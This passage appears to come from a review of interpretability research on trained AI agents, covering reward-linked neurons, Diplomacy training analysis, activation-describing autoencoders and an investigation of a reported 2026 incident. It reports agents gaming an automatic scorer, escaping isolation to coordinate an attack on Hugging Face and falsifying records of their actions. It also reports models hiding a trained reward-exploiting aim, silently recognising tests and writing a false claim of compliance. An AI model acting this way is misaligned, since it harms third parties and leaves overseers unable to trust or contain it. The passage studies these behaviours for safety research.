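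The researchers also switched off random groups of neurons and noted which groups did the most harm when switched off. About 30% of IPG's top neurons in Qwen were in those groups, compared with 9% for ordinary integrated gradients and 6% for a random choice. IPG is clearly better than the alternatives here, but most of the neurons it ranks highly were not among those identified by this direct test.

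IPG ranks neurons by how much they affect reward, regardless of why they affect it. If a model had learned to spot clues that reveal the answers to badly written test questions, the neurons that detect those clues would rank highly, and amplifying them might well raise accuracy.

### What changed during a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for behaviour that changed during training. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in writing and compete for territory. Only one of the two training runs improved the agent. Together, the runs produced 6,400 recorded games, each about 50,000 tokens long.

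Like an interestingness measure, their method gives numbers for each moment of a recording, but the numbers come from a model other than the trained agent. Google's Gemma processed the transcripts, and a sparse autoencoder turned its activations into about 262,000 features. The features therefore describe the text, not the inside of the agent.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's activity in the agent's own messages rose or fell with training. A language model then described the features and grouped related ones. One group of four features, including references to Napoleon, empires and royal titles, grew stronger as the agent took on an imperial persona. For comparison, other language models summarised the games and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

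Three experts rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. In a separate test, language-model judges had to identify which of two 250-token extracts came from early in training and which came from late. A hypothesis passed if showing it to the judges made them significantly more accurate.

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful (0–1) | Rated easy to apply (0–1) | Passed the judges' test |
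|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the judges got the least help from them. This is probably partly because the summaries describe strategy over a whole game, which is hard to recognise in 250 tokens.

The judges' test is also flawed because, for a behaviour that supposedly increased, the researchers took the late extract from a passage where the feature was active but chose the early extract at random. A judge who reads that imperial talk increases can pick the extract that mentions the emperor, and will usually be right even if such talk was equally common throughout. The test therefore shows mainly that a behaviour is recognisable. Yan and colleagues report about the same average improvement when both extracts were random, which eases this concern,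 but the improvement was only about 8 percentage points. None of the examples they print for summaries or single features is statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the pass rates of 21% and 45%.

Thirty-two people then did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 points, and the one about the imperial persona raised it by 35. But a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because some of the extracts contained no foreign language. Only one hypothesis from the summaries helped. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because each is based on about 15 answers.

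Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 from ten games with the hypotheses and ten without. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, that p-value is consistent with 20 games in each group, whereas ten in each would give about 0.05 or 0.06. Even a reliable improvement would show only that the hypotheses are useful advice, not that they explain why the trained agent won.

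The most convincing findings are simple ones the researchers could check by searching the text. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent during certain phases, and the agent learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. In the run that failed, the agent never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. The features showed this difference from the other run by the sixth batch of training, while the two runs' rewards diverged only at the ninth. Counting tool calls would presumably have shown the difference as early, but only if someone had thought to count them.

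### Fitting programs to a language model

It makes more sense to fit a distilled program to a language model's final answers or tool calls than to its exact text. Many different texts lead to the same final answer, and long texts are hard to reproduce exactly. Qwen's answers to the competition problems average about 550 tokens, so even 99% agreement per token, with independent errors, would reproduce only 0.4% of whole answers. Tool calls are easier to check. The Diplomacy agent had only ten tools, so a rule such as "When all orders are in, end the phase" is easy to compare with the recordings.

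An experiment by Anthropic shows what such a program might look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number unless its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. With the formula, it almost always gave an even number. The program "If the instructions reward even numbers, answer with an even number, else with an odd one" reproduces nearly all of this behaviour.

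The program has two weaknesses. The researchers call the behaviour brittle, so the program might need further tests to handle small changes in wording. It also has to test whether the instructions reward even numbers, and checking that in any possible text, unlike checking g = 1, takes an understanding of language. In practice the test would be another language model, so although the program is easy to read, its most important primitive would be as opaque as the network it is supposed to explain.

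### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of a language model in pairs to explain activations in readable text. The first copy in each pair receives the activations at one token and writes a short description. The second reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close. The pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

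The two copies could develop a private code, so a description might allow good reconstruction without meaning what it appears to mean. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But the descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. False statements stayed about equally common throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings come from checking statements against the input text, and statements about the model's internal reasoning can't be checked that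 way.

A true description can also leave out what causes an agent to act. The corridor agents have the same activations at a lit gap, so a perfect description would be "a gap one step away, with the light on" for both, and it wouldn't show whether the gap or the light makes each agent jump.

The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether the model used the information in them. In the odd-number experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty", turned the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In another test, Claude was writing a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. These results show that the descriptions captured something the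 model used, though imperfectly.

In practice, the descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the question. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

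They also looked for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 4% of recordings from ordinary coding work and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Making the questions more realistic never increased the number of flags. The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read, so they are useful only for comparing conditions.

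The hardest test used a model with a known hidden aim. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. AI investigators with access to the descriptions could identify the aim without seeing the training data, while features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them do so. However, the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant feature, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them.

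### Inferring motives after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published in August.

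Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given an impossible one looked for ways to get a pass from the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

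The evidence is more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. The agents' behaviour also supports the conclusion. They could already produce the answers the scorer wanted, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, and most of their messages in the period before the attack were about ways around that check.

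A chain of thought can leave out a motive. In one training transcript, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, broke a rule and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. Its text contained no reasoning about a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of its activations that presented the line as a way to mislead one. The agents in the July incident, however, wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they tampered with records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. Their chains of thought are therefore more credible evidence of why they attacked, though other motives may still be missing.

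METR lists several further caveats:

- OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.
- At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests, but subtler ones could have escaped notice.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they were deceptive.

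The other 95% or so were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. METR could not question this model or rerun the evaluation to see whether the agents would still attack if every task were solvable, or if they were told that nobody would check how they got their answers.
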